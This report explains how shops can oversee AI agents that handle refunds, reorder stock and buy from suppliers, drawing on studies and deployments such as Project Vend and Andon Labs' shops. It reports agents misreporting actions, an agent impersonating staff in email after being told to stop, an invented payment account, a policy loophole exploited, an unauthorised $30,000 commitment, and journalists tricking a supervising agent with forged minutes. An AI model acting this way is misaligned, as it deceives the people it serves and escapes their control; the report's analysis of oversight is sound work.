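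Writing the rule takes longer than reviewing one case. It also needs someone with the authority to weigh the cost of refunds against resale value and customers' goodwill, because the word "unused" doesn't settle that choice. Afterwards, customers with the same case should get the same answer far more often. If the rule is bad, the shop can fix it in one place.

*DRIP-R* reports a test in which the researchers added text to resolve ambiguities in the rules for 80 scenarios. Average scores, assigned by a language model, rose on every measure of quality, including by about a quarter of a point out of five for following the policy. The researchers don't report whether the agents then agreed more often, which would matter most to a shop.

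The researchers also tested a version of the policy that dictated the outcome, and it scored worse than the clarified policy. They attribute this to forced outcomes that contradicted the model's own reasoning. A shop should therefore probably define "unused" and explain the rule's purpose, rather than just tell the agent to refuse opened headphones.

Ng and colleagues compared written procedures with past cases as guidance for models handling complaints. Procedures worked better for all four models. GPT-5's average quality score, out of five, was 3.45 without guidance, 3.67 with past cases and 3.92 with a procedure. With both, it scored only 3.58, perhaps because it had trouble reconciling the examples with the general instructions. GPT-5 also did the scoring, but the other three models scored higher with procedures too.

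Deciding case by case can also produce rules that contradict each other. Cao (2026), in *Policy Loopholes in Agent Evaluation*, examined the policies in τ²-bench, the simulated service desk. Under its airline policy, passengers can't change a basic economy flight, but they can upgrade to a cabin whose flights can be changed. The policy doesn't say whether they may upgrade just to change the flight. The benchmark's maintainers later corrected the affected tasks one at a time, and they allowed this in one task but refused it in another under the same clause. A company whose supervisors each decide their own escalated cases can easily end up with contradictory rules too.

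Anthropic reports that its model Opus 4.5 failed a τ²-bench task because it found a loophole in the policy, although the customer got a better solution. *Claude Opus 4.5*, a post on the newsletter thezvi, quotes the company's account of two such loopholes, including the cabin upgrade. The model stopped using the loopholes when more explicit wording made clear that the airline meant to block every route to a change.

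Software can sometimes block an action that the policy leaves unclear, so that no one has to interpret the policy. Cao found two unclear points in the retail policy, including whether a customer may cancel an order after modifying it. Neither affected any of the 114 retail tasks, because the order system rejected further changes to a modified order. In the airline simulation, where the system checked less, gaps in the policy affected seven of 50 tasks.

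A shop can look for such gaps before customers find them. Cao tests whether each clause covers the situation, deals with borderline cases, fits with the other clauses and avoids unstated assumptions. The word "unused" fails on borderline cases because the policy doesn't define where testing ends and use begins. The shop can find more gaps by giving the agent each past request several times and looking at those where its answers differ.

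A person should decide some refund requests. If a customer wants to return a worn suit because a funeral was postponed, the shop may never get the same request again, and writing a rule for it would be wasted effort. The shop can give an employee a small budget for such exceptions. If the same exception recurs often, the shop should write a rule for it.

### Why wrong refusals stay hidden

A clear rule reduces wrong refusals, but the shop still needs a way to find those that remain. Suppose an agent refuses 1,000 claims a month and should have granted 80 of them. Forty percent of the wrongly refused customers appeal, and the reviewer corrects 70 percent of the mistakes. The shop sees about 22 overturned refusals and may conclude that about 2 percent of its agent's refusals are wrong, when the true figure is 8 percent. Most of the other wrongly refused customers lose the money, and some buy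 elsewhere.

Agents can also turn customers away without refusing anything. An agent might ask for another photograph, then for the order number again, until the customer closes the chat. In *DRIP-R*, about 8 percent of conversations ended with the customer giving up, and a shop that counts only refusals would miss these cases.

Customers who don't push for a refund are probably also less likely to appeal. If agents treat them slightly worse, a shop that relies on appeals will mostly correct mistakes it made with more insistent customers.

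### Approving, sampling or waiting for appeals

A person can approve each refusal before the customer hears of it, check a random sample afterwards, or reconsider a refusal when the customer appeals. The table compares these three methods for the same 1,000 refusals. Each review costs $3, the reviewer catches 70 percent of mistakes, and 10 percent of the customers the agent rightly refused also appeal.

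| Method | Refusals reviewed | Cost | Wrong refusals corrected | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approve every refusal | 1,000 | $3,000 | 56 | Every refused customer waits |
| Easy appeal | 124 | $372 | 22 | Misses customers who stay silent |
| Random sample of 100 | 100 | $300 | 6 | Leaves most mistakes uncorrected |

Appeals are the cheapest way to correct mistakes, because customers who know they are right come forward themselves. Having a reviewer approve every refusal corrects about 34 more mistakes than appeals do and costs $2,628 more. If a wrong refusal costs $90 on average, including the money owed and the chance of losing the customer, the extra reviews prevent about $3,000 in losses and are just worth their cost. If only 50 of the 1,000 refusals were wrong, the extra reviews would cost about $2,700 and prevent only $1,900 in losses. They would be worth even less if reviewers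 also overturned correct refusals.

A sensible default is to offer every customer an easy appeal and to examine a random sample of the refusals that nobody appealed, including conversations that customers abandoned. If the sample shows that the agent often wrongly refuses one type of claim, refusals of that type can require a person's approval before they go out. Refusals that involve a large sum or accuse the customer of fraud should require that approval whatever the average error rate.

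A refusal is easy to appeal only if it includes the reason, the clause behind it, and a button that sends the case to a person. The customer should be able to add new facts without resending the old ones.

The shop shouldn't have the same agent decide the appeal. If two runs of an agent agree only a third of the time, the result of a second run depends largely on chance.

### When to hand the conversation over

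The agent should hand the case to a person when the customer asks for one, as the law in some places requires. It should also hand over when a clause has two reasonable readings that lead to different amounts and the shop hasn't settled which one applies. A customer who disputes the shop's records needs someone who can investigate them. The agent should also hand over if it has asked for the same information twice without success, because a third request is unlikely to help.

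Handing over too many cases is also a problem. In *DRIP-R*, conversations that ended in a handover scored at or near the top for following the policy, while those that ended in a refund tended to lose points towards the end. A shop that judged its agent only on compliance could reward it for handing over every hard case. The shop should also track what its employees decide. If they resolve nearly every handover about headphones in the same way, the shop should make that answer the rule.

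The employee needs the customer's request in the original words, along with any photographs, the order and the earlier claims. The agent should also pass on which records it checked, which clause is in doubt, what it has promised the customer and why it is handing over the case. Because agents sometimes report actions they never took, the employee should be able to open the full conversation and the payment record as well as read the agent's summary. The employee also needs the authority to pay the refund.

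Agents often try to resolve a complaint before they understand it. Ng and colleagues found that when three models first offered compensation, they had been told, on average, between a fifth and a quarter of the customer's story. Qwen3-32B made its first offer in its opening reply 92 percent of the time.

When the researchers gave agents the whole story at the start, the agents handled complaints better and offered moderately more compensation. An employee who receives only the note "wants refund, opened headphones" has about as little information as an agent at the start of a chat. The agent should therefore collect the relevant facts before handing over the case. But if the customer has asked for a person, it should hand over immediately with the facts it has, because more questions would only delay the customer.

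### Customers who give up

Customers give up much more often with some agents than with others. In Ng and colleagues' retail scenarios, 3 percent of simulated customers abandoned the conversation with GPT-5, 14 percent with DeepSeek-V4-Pro and 48 percent with GPT-4o mini. The customers were language models with no money at stake, and the agents had no access to a company's full policies or systems, so the figures are more useful for comparing agents than for predicting how often real customers will give up.

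An agent can keep customers in the conversation by paying them, so a low rate of lost customers isn't enough to show that it handles complaints well. Qwen3-32B lost only 6 percent of retail customers, but its average compensation offer was more than 50 percent larger than GPT-5's.

A shop can check whether its customers get stuck. It can count how many customers who ask for a person reach one, and measure how long that takes. When a conversation ends without an outcome, it can look for a later phone call, a disputed card payment or a customer who stopped ordering. It can contact a few customers who went silent and ask whether they still have the problem. If a customer asked for a person and the agent replied with another question, the shop should count the conversation as a failure, even if the customer never wrote again.

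## Reordering stock

A reviewer can compare a refund with the policy on the day the agent decides it. A stock order is harder to judge because nobody knows yet how much customers will buy. Even later, the sales won't reliably show whether the agent ordered carefully, since they depend partly on chance. On the day, a reviewer can only check how the agent arrived at the quantity, and for everyday products can compare it with a standard calculation.

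### The base-stock rule

The base-stock rule sets a target for a product's total stock, both on the shelf and on order. Each time the shop orders, it buys enough to get back to the target.

Suppose a shop sells an average of 20 bottles of dish soap a day, with a standard deviation of 6, a measure of how much daily sales vary. (The shop and its figures are illustrations, here and below.) It orders every day and the supplier takes four days to deliver, so each order has to cover five days of sales, or 100 bottles on average. Good and bad days partly cancel out, so the standard deviation over five days is 6 × √5, or about 13.4. If the shop wants a 90 percent chance of having enough, it needs 1.28 standard deviations on top of the average:

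5 × 20 + 1.28 × 6 × √5 ≈ 117

With 37 bottles on the shelf and 60 on their way, the shop has 97 and orders 20.

The 90 percent service target comes from comparing what a sale earns with what it costs to keep an unsold bottle for a day. If a sale earns 90 cents and keeping a bottle costs 10 cents a day, the best target is 0.90 ÷ (0.90 + 0.10), or 90 percent. If the two amounts were equal, the best target would be 50 percent and the shop would hold no safety stock.

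Some versions also limit the size of each order. Baek, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *AI Agents for Inventory Control*, use a limit of one period's average demand plus a safety margin, or about 30 bottles here. The limit stops a burst of sales from triggering a huge order, but slows recovery from a real shortage.

### Stock that is recorded but not coming

The rule depends on an accurate record of what is on its way. Suppose the supplier lost a shipment of 40 bottles, but the shop's system still lists it as in transit. The shop has 57 bottles, not the 97 on record, so the formula gives an order of 20 when the shop should order 60.

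The same error affects every later order until someone corrects the record. The shop believes it keeps 117 bottles on the shelf or on the way, but it keeps only 77. It can therefore sell at most 77 bottles in five days, when customers want about 100, so it loses nearly a quarter of its sales.

A planner, the employee responsible for stock levels, could approve these orders every day without noticing a problem, because 20 bottles is the usual quantity. To notice it, the planner would need to see each shipment's expected arrival date. Ordinary code can check this with less work by flagging any shipment that has taken longer than the supplier's slowest past delivery.

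Once someone writes off the lost shipment, a shop that limits orders to 30 bottles needs about four days to get back to its target. The planner may want to lift the limit for that one order.

### What a language model adds

Baek and colleagues tested whether a language model can correct such problems. They built 1,320 simulated ordering problems, 720 with invented demand patterns and 600 based on weekly sales of 200 H&M products. In each problem, the seller reorders one product over 47 or 50 periods. The score is the profit as a share of what the seller would earn by meeting all demand with no stock ever left over, so even an excellent method scores below 1.

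The table gives the results for Gemini 3 Flash, one of three models tested. With reliable delivery, orders arrived immediately or after four periods. With unreliable delivery, they took one, two or three periods or never arrived, each with equal probability.

| Who sets the quantity | All problems | H&M products, reliable delivery | All products, unreliable delivery |
|---|---|---|---|
| Formula alone | 0.445 | 0.486 | 0.154 |
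| Model alone | 0.494 | 0.488 | 0.353 |
| Model, after seeing the formula's suggestion | 0.538 | 0.525 | 0.385 |
| Formula, using the model's forecast | 0.501 | 0.537 | 0.218 |

If delivery is reliable, it works best to have the model forecast demand and the formula calculate the order. The model's forecast can take into account the product description, the date and buying patterns such as people buying swimwear before summer. The formula does the arithmetic on stock in transit, which the model often gets wrong.

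When shipments go missing, it is better for the model to set the order quantity. In one case, the formula produced an order of zero because it counted 936 units of a strap top as in transit. Because several shipments were long overdue, the model reduced the count to 390 and ordered 210. When the model only supplied a forecast, it could not correct the formula's count for lost shipments. A company could fix this by having the model or ordinary code mark shipments as missing, then using the formula to calculate the order.

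Few suppliers lose a quarter of their orders, so the average over all problems overstates how useful it usually is to let the model set the quantity. The formula was also deliberately simple. It weighted all past sales equally and ignored seasons and trends, which better forecasting software can account for. The benefit also depends on the model. With GPT-5 Mini, the model alone and both combinations scored about 0.46.

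The model also made mistakes that the formula didn't. In a test where average demand stayed at about 100 throughout, the model treated one period's sales of 145 as a permanent rise in demand. It forecast 145 to 150 for the next period, but sales were 115. When the test used invented demand with no trend or seasonal pattern, and deliveries were reliable, the formula alone scored 0.802 and the model alone 0.653.

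The model on its own also barely adjusted its orders to the cost of excess stock. It had stock left over in 74 percent of periods when the best service target was 50 percent, and in 76 percent when the best target was 95 percent. With steady demand, a four-period delivery time and a 50 percent target, the formula scored 0.519 and the model 0.015. A shop that lets a model choose quantities directly should therefore be most careful with goods that are expensive to keep.

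### When people had the last word

Baek and colleagues then had 69 people in a classroom play an ordering game with three of the real products. The researchers assigned each participant a different way of working for each product, in random order, and registered their hypotheses in advance.

The model scored 0.482 on average when it saw the formula's suggestion and placed orders without a person. When participants read the model's suggestion and its reasons and then set the order themselves, the average was 0.534. When the model placed the orders and participants could send it written guidance every four periods, the average was 0.464, no better than when the model worked without a person.

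The formula alone scored 0.376 on the same products, and participants who saw only its suggestion scored 0.466. People therefore did better than both the formula and the model when they made each decision, but not when they gave occasional guidance. Baek and colleagues point out that a stronger model or a better way of giving that guidance could change the second result.

Participants departed from the model's suggestion mainly in three situations. They reacted to sudden changes in demand, often right after a spike. For a blazer, they ordered less than the model suggested in summer and more as autumn approached. They also ordered more when shipments had gone missing, because the model sometimes overlooked the loss and followed the formula. The model corrects the formula for these same kinds of problem, and people help by catching some that the model misses.

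The study doesn't report how much profit each kind of change earned. The benefit varied by product. For the blazer, where the model already did well, participants working with it did about as well on average as the better of the two, participants alone or the model alone. Baek and colleagues estimate that at least 30 to 60 percent of participants, depending on the product, did better with the model than either they or the model would have done alone, which is uncommon in research on people working with AI.

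A shop's planners might not achieve the same gain. The participants played a voluntary game in class, saw one product at a time and reviewed every order. A planner who spent 30 seconds on each of 10,000 products would need 83 hours.

The result suggests that reviews can be worthwhile even for products with fairly small profits. People added 0.052 to the score, or about 5 percent of the highest possible profit. If a two-minute review of a weekly order costs $1 and the gain is the same, the review pays for itself on any product that could earn more than about $19 a week. But one of the three products had missing shipments. If a shop detected those with code, the planner would have less to correct, so the gain per review would be smaller and the $19 threshold would be higher.

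### Planners' changes in real companies

Companies dealt with this question long before language models, because planners have always been able to change what ordering software recommends. Baek and colleagues cite a 2009 study in which Fildes, Goodwin and colleagues examined demand forecasts at four companies. Small changes by staff tended to make the software's forecasts less accurate, while large changes tended to improve them.

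One likely reason is that people make large changes when they know something specific, such as the start date of a promotion. They may make small changes only because the number feels a little low. *Against Your Better Judgment*, which draws on four case studies and a survey of 149 forecasters, likewise recommends limiting how much people adjust statistical forecasts.

Two field experiments at retailers of vehicle parts measured profit directly, rather than accuracy. The first, *Field Experiment on the Profit Implications of Merchants’ Discretionary Power* (Kesavan and Kushwaha, 2020), found that merchants' overrides of the software's decisions reduced profitability by 5.77 percent. Overrides raised profitability for products whose sales were still growing but lowered it for mature and declining ones.

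The second experiment had a different overall result. Kesavan, Kushwaha and Steele (2025), in *Profit Implications of Judgmental Adjustments to Forecast Inputs*, let merchants change the forecast that went into the software instead of the decision that came out. This raised profit by an average of 4.92 percent compared with leaving everything to the software. The experiment covered 17,476 products from 96 suppliers but only 24 merchants, according to the paper's web appendix.

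Neither experiment directly compared changing forecasts with changing quantities, so they do not establish that people should change forecasts and never quantities. Differences in the software, the products or the merchants could also explain the results. Both experiments also appear to concern which parts each store should carry, a slower decision than how many bottles to reorder today. Still, the simulations with reliable delivery support changing forecasts, since their best results also came from using judgment in the forecast and letting the formula set the quantity.

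Planners may also change an order for reasons of their own. In *Ordering Behavior in Retail Stores and Implications for Automated Replenishment*, Van Donselaar and colleagues (2010) studied 19,417 product-store combinations at a supermarket chain and found that store managers consistently changed the automated order advice. The researchers note that managers may do so because their incentives differ from the system's goal of minimising costs, or because they think the system is missing something.

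In the second case, the change is useful information. If managers keep moving orders away from Saturdays because nobody has time to unpack them, the company can add the cost of Saturday unpacking to the software.

### When orders swing but demand doesn't

A reviewer who checks orders one at a time can also miss supply chain problems caused by a series of orders that each look reasonable.

The Beer Game, a management exercise from the 1960s, is the classic demonstration of the bullwhip effect, in which a small rise in customer demand typically grows into large swings in orders at the factory. In the game, a retailer orders from a wholesaler, the wholesaler from a distributor and the distributor from a factory. Deliveries usually take two weeks, and only the retailer sees what customers buy.

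In *Reliability and Effectiveness of Autonomous AI Agents in Supply Chain Management*, Long, Simchi-Levi and colleagues (2026) replaced all four players with language-model agents. On average, costs were 77 percent lower than those of student teams for agents based on Qwen-3 4B, a small model, and 33 percent lower for agents based on GPT-5 mini.

But the agents behaved differently from game to game, even with identical customer demand. Over 30 games, GPT-5 mini's average cost was 3,927 and its worst was 8,644. For Qwen-3 4B, the figures were 1,585 and 2,847. Differences between games were small at the retailer and grew towards the factory and as the weeks passed. Long and colleagues call this "agent bullwhip".

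They then held customer demand at four units every week. The agents' orders still varied from game to game, and the variation still grew towards the factory and over time. Since demand never changed, the variation had to come from the agents.

The base-stock calculation helps explain this. In the dish soap example, the target includes five days of expected sales, so raising the forecast by two bottles a day raises the target by ten. Suppose customers buy exactly 20 bottles every day, but the agent's forecast is 22 on Monday, 18 on Tuesday and 20 on Wednesday. The shop orders 30 bottles on Monday, none on Tuesday and 30 on Wednesday. The total of 60 matches its sales, but the supplier sees daily orders swing between 30 and zero. If the supplier also uses an agent, that agent's forecast may swing even more.

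Agents also tend to give too little weight to stock already on its way. *Dynamics of Cognitive Heterogeneity* (Jiang, Hong and colleagues, 2026) found this in DeepSeek and GPT models playing the same game, even though demand followed a known and stable pattern. Orders swung more widely at each step towards the factory. With a simple rule that tracked recent demand, the swings showed no statistically significant increase from step to step.

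People make the same mistake, and human players' orders in earlier studies varied much more than the agents' did. A planner who sees an empty shelf and approves an extra 40 bottles when 60 are due tomorrow makes the problem worse. Adding a person to each step therefore won't necessarily reduce the swings in orders.

### Why approving each order may miss the problem

On Monday, the planner in the dish soap example sees an order for 30 bottles with a note that demand seems to be rising. The quantity and the reason are both plausible, and the order is well within any sensible authority limit. On Tuesday there is no order, so nothing enters the approval queue and the planner doesn't see the second half of the swing.

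The pattern becomes visible only over several weeks. For each product, code can divide the variation in orders by the variation in sales. A ratio far above 1 can be harmless, for example if the supplier sells only full cases of 24, so the shop should compare the ratio with what it was before the agent took over. The supplier's records may show the problem sooner, because swings are larger further up the supply chain.

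Running the agent several times on the same data, as with refunds, can reveal the problem before it places any orders. If its proposals range from 0 to 30 bottles, its forecast is too unstable to use directly. Taking the most common answer may not help. Long and colleagues tried this with 10 and then 100 answers for every order, and the variation between games remained.

Capping each agent's total spending worked better. When Long and colleagues set the cap at twice total customer demand, Qwen-3 4B's average cost fell by 22 percent and its highest cost by 45 percent. The standard deviation of its costs fell from 26 to 12 percent of the average. In a simulation, researchers know total demand in advance, but a shop has to base the cap on a forecast. A cap that is too tight will block orders during a real surge, so someone should be able to raise it quickly.

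Training the agents on the costs of the whole supply chain helped even more and brought Qwen-3 4B's average cost down to 952. Most shops can't do this, because they don't control the model or know their suppliers' costs. Training each agent only on its own costs gave worse results than no training.

Sharing information is often easier. When Long and colleagues told every agent what customers were currently buying, costs fell by 7 to 38 percent, depending on the model. Sharing stock levels helped little in their study and often made the swings worse, but in Jiang and colleagues' experiments, sharing stock levels and unfilled orders reduced the swings. The two studies used different models and demand patterns, so a company should test which data helps its own agent.

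For everyday products, it may be best to keep the forecast fixed until the agent proposes a change, and to have a planner approve large forecast changes instead of individual orders. A forecast change affects every later order, so one review covers weeks of purchases. The planner also gets to consider questions that a person may be able to answer, such as whether the new café next door will keep buying soap.

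### Automatic ordering today

Software commonly places or recommends stock orders, but most of the published evidence doesn't name the retailer. One exception is a 2023 study, cited by Baek and colleagues, that compares Alibaba's replenishment system with human buyers. Baek and colleagues also tested a kind of inventory model that they say large companies widely use to recommend orders.

Handling exceptions can involve a lot of work. *Understanding Supply Chain Replenishment Decisions* describes an unnamed retailer whose system orders stock for its stores automatically, though category managers can override it. The data cover more than 300,000 decisions by 60 managers over several months, or about 5,000 per manager, which is more than anyone can investigate carefully.

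These systems mostly use fixed formulas or statistical forecasts. They show that retailers can manage orders by exception, but not how often a language-model agent would order the wrong quantity. Baek and colleagues ran their tests on H&M's sales data, which also don't show how H&M places orders. A shop that adopts an agent therefore needs its own record of how the agent performs. It can have the agent propose orders for a few months while the old system places the actual orders, and then compare the results.

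### Which orders a planner should see

The evidence supports sending a planner the orders where the records may be wrong or where a person is likely to know something the data don't show. *Introducing Human Discretion to Predictive Analytics*, a summary of research at a large retailer, reports that managers improved forecasts when there was little sales history or a lot of uncertainty. But they could make forecasts worse when others in the company pressured them or when they had the wrong incentives.

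Code can find most of these cases. The thresholds in the table are examples, and a shop should adjust them as it learns which reviews lead to changes.

| Exception | How code finds it | What the planner decides |
|---|---|---|
| Missing shipment | It is later than the supplier's slowest past delivery | Whether to write it off and lift the order limit |
| Doubtful stock count | The system shows plenty of stock, but a fast-selling product has stopped selling | Whether someone should count the shelf |
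| New product | It has less than eight weeks of sales | The starting forecast |
| Sudden forecast change | The agent's forecast differs from the recent average by more than 30 percent | Whether there is a lasting reason |
| Known event | The calendar shows a promotion, a holiday or a store closure | How much to raise or lower the forecast |
| Swinging orders | Orders vary much more than sales, compared with the past | Whether to return to a fixed forecast |
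| Last order of a season | The product is on a list of goods the shop can't return or sell later | The final quantity |
| Spending | The order or the total for the period is over its limit | Whether the need is real |

Order size alone is a poor guide to which orders need review. If the shop orders 100 too many bottles of dish soap, it can order less over the next five days, and the extra storage costs at most about $30. If it orders 100 too many yogurts at $1 each and has to throw them away, it loses $100. Running short of 100 bottles of soap would cost $90 in lost profit, so orders that are too small deserve as much attention as large ones. The review queue should include products that are low in stock but that the agent didn't reorder.

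When a planner disagrees with an order, the system should prompt them to identify what is wrong with the inputs. If a shipment is lost, the planner marks it as lost. If a promotion starts on Monday, the planner enters the expected extra sales and the end date. The formula then recalculates this order and later ones, and the forecast returns to normal when the promotion ends. If the planner only changes the order quantity from 20 to 60, this order is corrected but the error in the inputs remains for the next one.

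Small changes without a stated reason probably do more harm than good. The shop can test this on its own products by recording what the agent proposed, what the planner ordered and what customers bought. If a planner's changes of less than 10 percent don't improve results after a few months, the system can stop offering the option to make them. For a mature product with steady sales and reliable deliveries, the shop can let the agent order within its limits and have the planner review orders only when code raises one of these exceptions.

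## New suppliers, negotiated prices and payment

When an agent reorders dish soap from the usual supplier, it repeats a choice that somebody at the company has already made. The company knows that the supplier is real and delivers, and the price is roughly the same as last time, so the main remaining risk is ordering the wrong quantity. When the agent buys from a new supplier, or from an old one on new terms, it also has to decide whom to trust and what to promise.

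Suppose an office needs 200 chairs, its usual supplier has none, and the agent finds a website that sells them for $50 each. (Sums without a named source are illustrations.) The site may belong to a furniture maker, or to someone who copied a furniture maker's photographs. The agent has no past deliveries from the site to go by, and its record on repeat orders doesn't show how well it can tell a real supplier from a fake one.

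### From request to payment

In a company without agents, several people handle such a purchase. An employee asks for the chairs, and a manager agrees to pay for them. A buyer picks the supplier. If the supplier is new, somebody checks that it is a registered business and enters its bank account in the company's supplier list. The buyer sends a purchase order, the warehouse counts what arrives, and the supplier sends an invoice.

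Before paying, the accounts department compares the order, the delivery record and the invoice, a check called the three-way match. If the order was for 200 chairs at $50, the warehouse counted 180 and the invoice is for $10,000, the invoice matches the order but not the delivery. The company then pays $9,000 or waits for the last 20 chairs. Ordinary code can do the comparison. Companies usually let small differences through, say 2 percent, so a supplier who knows the tolerance can overcharge a little every time. The code should therefore also total each supplier's differences.

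A successful match means only that the company is paying for what it ordered and received. If the same chairs cost $35 elsewhere, or nobody needed them, the three documents still match. The check compares quantities and prices, not bank accounts, so it won't stop a payment for the right amount from going to the wrong person. Warehouse staff can't confirm receipt of a consultant's advice, so whoever asked for it has to.

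The match also depends on the documents coming from different people. If the agent marks the chairs as delivered because the supplier emailed to say so, both the delivery record and the invoice are based on the supplier's claims. The match will then succeed even if the supplier never shipped the chairs or isn't a real business.

### Restoring the separation of duties

An agent with access to all these systems can do every job in the purchasing process except unloading the truck. The table shows which checks this removes and how a company can restore them.

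| Steps one agent combines | What may go unnoticed | How to separate them again |
|---|---|---|
| Requesting goods and approving the purchase | Nobody needs the goods | The manager whose budget pays approves the request, or sets a budget for that kind of item |
| Adding a supplier and ordering from it | The supplier is fake or unsuitable | The agent can order only from suppliers that a person has admitted |
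| Ordering goods and recording the delivery | Goods are missing or damaged | The warehouse's own count creates the delivery record |
| Changing bank details and paying | The money goes to a fraudster | A person confirms the account, and the payment system takes it only from the supplier list |

Giving each step to a different agent helps only if each agent has its own login with access to that step alone. If four agents share one login, each of them can carry out all four steps. A business with two employees can't give each of the four steps to a different person, but the owner can keep control of the supplier list and the release of payments.

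Written instructions are a poor substitute for these restrictions. The startup Andon Labs has an agent called Mona run a café in Stockholm. According to PYMNTS's *Andon Labs Handed an AI a Café and Business Boomed*, Mona wrote to the alcohol licensing department under employees' names because it expected officials to answer a person faster. Staff told it to stop, but it did it again under another colleague's name. An agent that can send email as a manager can also forge the manager's approval, so the approval has to come through the manager's own login, which the agent can't use.

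### Project Vend and the supervising agent

A company could try to restore the separation more cheaply by having a second agent approve the first one's actions. Anthropic tried something similar in a shop at its San Francisco office.

Anthropic's *Project Vend* describes the first phase, in 2025, when Claude Sonnet 3.7 ran the shop for about a month. The agent, nicknamed Claudius, chose the stock, set the prices and dealt with customers over Slack. It was good at finding suppliers. When somebody asked for a Dutch brand of chocolate milk, it quickly found two sellers of Dutch products. After an employee jokingly asked for a tungsten cube and others followed, Claudius bought many metal cubes and offered them for less than it had paid, which caused the steepest fall in the shop's value. For a time it also told customers to pay into an account it had made up. Andon Labs played the wholesaler,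 so this phase did not test whether the agent would notice a dishonest supplier.

Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) reports that the second phase went better. Newer models ran shops in three cities, and weeks with losses largely disappeared. The agent, Claudius, still couldn't pay for anything itself and had to check with a person before each purchase. Anthropic counts compulsory procedures among the changes that helped most. For example, Claudius had to research the cost and delivery time before quoting a price, which made its prices higher and its promises more realistic. But the newer models and better tools were introduced in the same period, and employees grew tired of haggling, so nobody can tell how much of the improvement came from the procedures.

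The supervising agent was less useful. Anthropic gave Claudius a chief executive, an agent called Seymour Cash, which set sales targets and whose approval was required for financial decisions. Discounts fell by about 80 percent and giveaways by half, but refunds tripled and store credits doubled. Cash approved requests to treat customers leniently about eight times as often as it refused them. Anthropic suspects that the shop made money in spite of Cash, which ran on the same model as Claudius and shared many of its weaknesses.

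PolicyGuard, the second-model check from the refund tests, did better than Cash, but it had a checklist and the company's records, while Cash had targets and Claudius's reports. A supervising agent probably needs its own rules and evidence to be a useful approver.

Both agents also missed a legal problem. An engineer asked for a contract to buy onions in January at a price fixed in advance, and Cash worked out terms for 400 pounds at $0.65 a pound. Another employee pointed out that a 1958 US law bans such contracts. The deal was worth $260, so almost no spending limit would have stopped it, but a rule that sends unfamiliar kinds of contract to a person would have.

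The Wall Street Journal had its own Claudius for three weeks in late 2025. Joanna Stern reports, in an account republished by To Vima, that journalists talked the first version into buying a PlayStation 5, a live fish and several bottles of wine, and giving them all away. The shop was soon more than $1,000 in the red. The second version, with Cash in charge, refused such requests until a reporter produced forged minutes in which a board suspended Cash's approval powers. Cash accepted the minutes, and the shop's prices dropped to zero again.

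These journalists were trying to break the system, and the model had fewer safeguards than the one Anthropic sells. A supplier may be less inventive but has more to gain. If a setting in the payment system determines who may approve a purchase, a forged document can't change it.

### Later shops and a simulated market

In April 2026, Andon Labs opened a shop in San Francisco run by another agent, Luna, with a budget of $100,000. Luna ordered 1,000 toilet seat covers for the staff bathroom and then listed them as merchandise, according to NDTV's *Meet Luna, An AI Bot Running Boutique Store With 2 Human Employees*. The Stockholm café's agent bought 3,000 gloves, and 120 eggs for a kitchen without a stove. Moneywise reports that Andon Labs' staff still approve Luna's significant purchases. But a review based on price can easily miss mistakes like these, because the goods are cheap. It would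 be better to require review whenever an agent orders something the shop has never bought before.

Neither business makes money, though reports of the San Francisco shop's losses conflict. Entrepreneur's *They Gave an AI Bot a Storefront, 3 Employees and $100,000* puts them at $62,000 after four months. A month later, etailment's *KI-Agentin Luna* (2026) reported that just over $60,000 was still in the account, so one report may have confused the money lost with the money left. etailment also reported revenue of about $20,000 and AI costs of about the same amount. The Stockholm café had sold more than $5,700 worth of goods when AP's *The barista is human* (2026) appeared in May. By November, according to Tuutti's *Mona, the AI running a Stockholm café, still can’t turn a profit* (2026), it had fewer than 10 purchases on most days, and on many days the AI cost at least as much as the café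 took in. Both businesses are experiments, and such losses have many causes besides bad purchasing.

A simulation allows a fairer comparison. *Business Arena* (Pan, Lian and colleagues, 2026) had 15 leading models each run a trading business that bought from suppliers and sold to other companies, using products, prices and delivery times from real Alibaba listings. The models had to judge noisy signals about demand, commit money before they knew the result and get the approvals each market required. They lost money in 51 percent of runs, and only four of the 15 kept their starting capital in every run.

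The Alibaba researchers also wrote fixed strategies that used only information available to the models. On average, the best strategy earned more than twice as much as the best model. It kept running estimates of demand and profit and used them to set prices and restock. The result covers the whole business, so it doesn't show how well the models chose suppliers, but it suggests having code do more of the calculation.

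### Negotiation without a person

Large companies already let software negotiate with some suppliers. The best-known vendor is Pactum, whose software mostly handles "tail spend", the many small contracts that human negotiators don't have time for. Pactum says that its clients usually start by letting the software handle their lowest-value deals, typically those under $50,000, without a person. CPOstrategy's *Pactum powering SAP and beyond via agentic AI* (2025) gives a figure of $150,000, but this refers to the spending the product is aimed at, not to deals that go through without a person.

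The published results also come from Pactum. Pactum's *Estimate your ROI with AI negotiation* cites more than 11,000 completed negotiations covering over $131 million in spending, or roughly $12,000 each, which fits the claim that companies begin with small deals. In Fortune (2021), Pactum's Martin Rand said that a large customer like Walmart gained 2.8 to 6.8 percent in profitability on each supplier deal the software negotiated. If nobody would otherwise have negotiated those deals, a human negotiator might have gained something too. Pactum also advertises that 82 percent of suppliers preferred its software to a human negotiator, perhaps because they found it quicker or because it conceded more.

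Independent measurements of the savings from AI negotiation are hard to find. *How AI Is Reshaping Supplier Negotiations*, from MIT's logistics centre, describes Walmart using AI to negotiate replenishment terms for frequently purchased, low-margin items without human approval. This is evidence that companies use AI this way, but not that it saves them money. A company can measure the savings by randomly assigning similar contracts to AI or to its usual process, then comparing the full terms and late deliveries a year later.

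The full terms matter because an agent can get a lower price by accepting other obligations. Suppose it may commit up to $50,000, and a cleaning firm offers 3 percent off a $40,000 annual contract in return for a three-year term. Accepting saves $1,200 a year, and the agent stays within its limit if the system counts only one year's price. But the company has committed to paying $116,400 over the full term. If it moves out of the office after the first year, it may still owe $77,600 for the remaining two.

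### The $30,000 speaking slot

In 2026, an agent made a promise its user couldn't afford. Sebastian Heyneman, the founder of a small technology company in San Francisco, told an agent from the company Tasklet to get him a chance to speak at the World Economic Forum in Davos. It got him a slot for $30,000. CBS News' *AI "agents" can do your shopping. Should you let them?*, which relays the story from the New York Times, quotes Tasklet's founder, Andrew Lee, as saying that such problems can arise when a user's instructions conflict. Tasklet doesn't recommend its agents for shopping.

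Better instructions might have helped, but a user can't foresee every way an agent might reach a goal. Heyneman had asked for an opportunity, which may not have sounded like a purchase. A spending limit in a payment system might not have helped either, because an agent can accept an offer by email and the invoice can come later. Whether the user then has to pay depends on the rules on authority described earlier. An agent that writes to outsiders therefore needs to be blocked from accepting any offer with a price, a deadline or a cancellation fee until a person has seen it.

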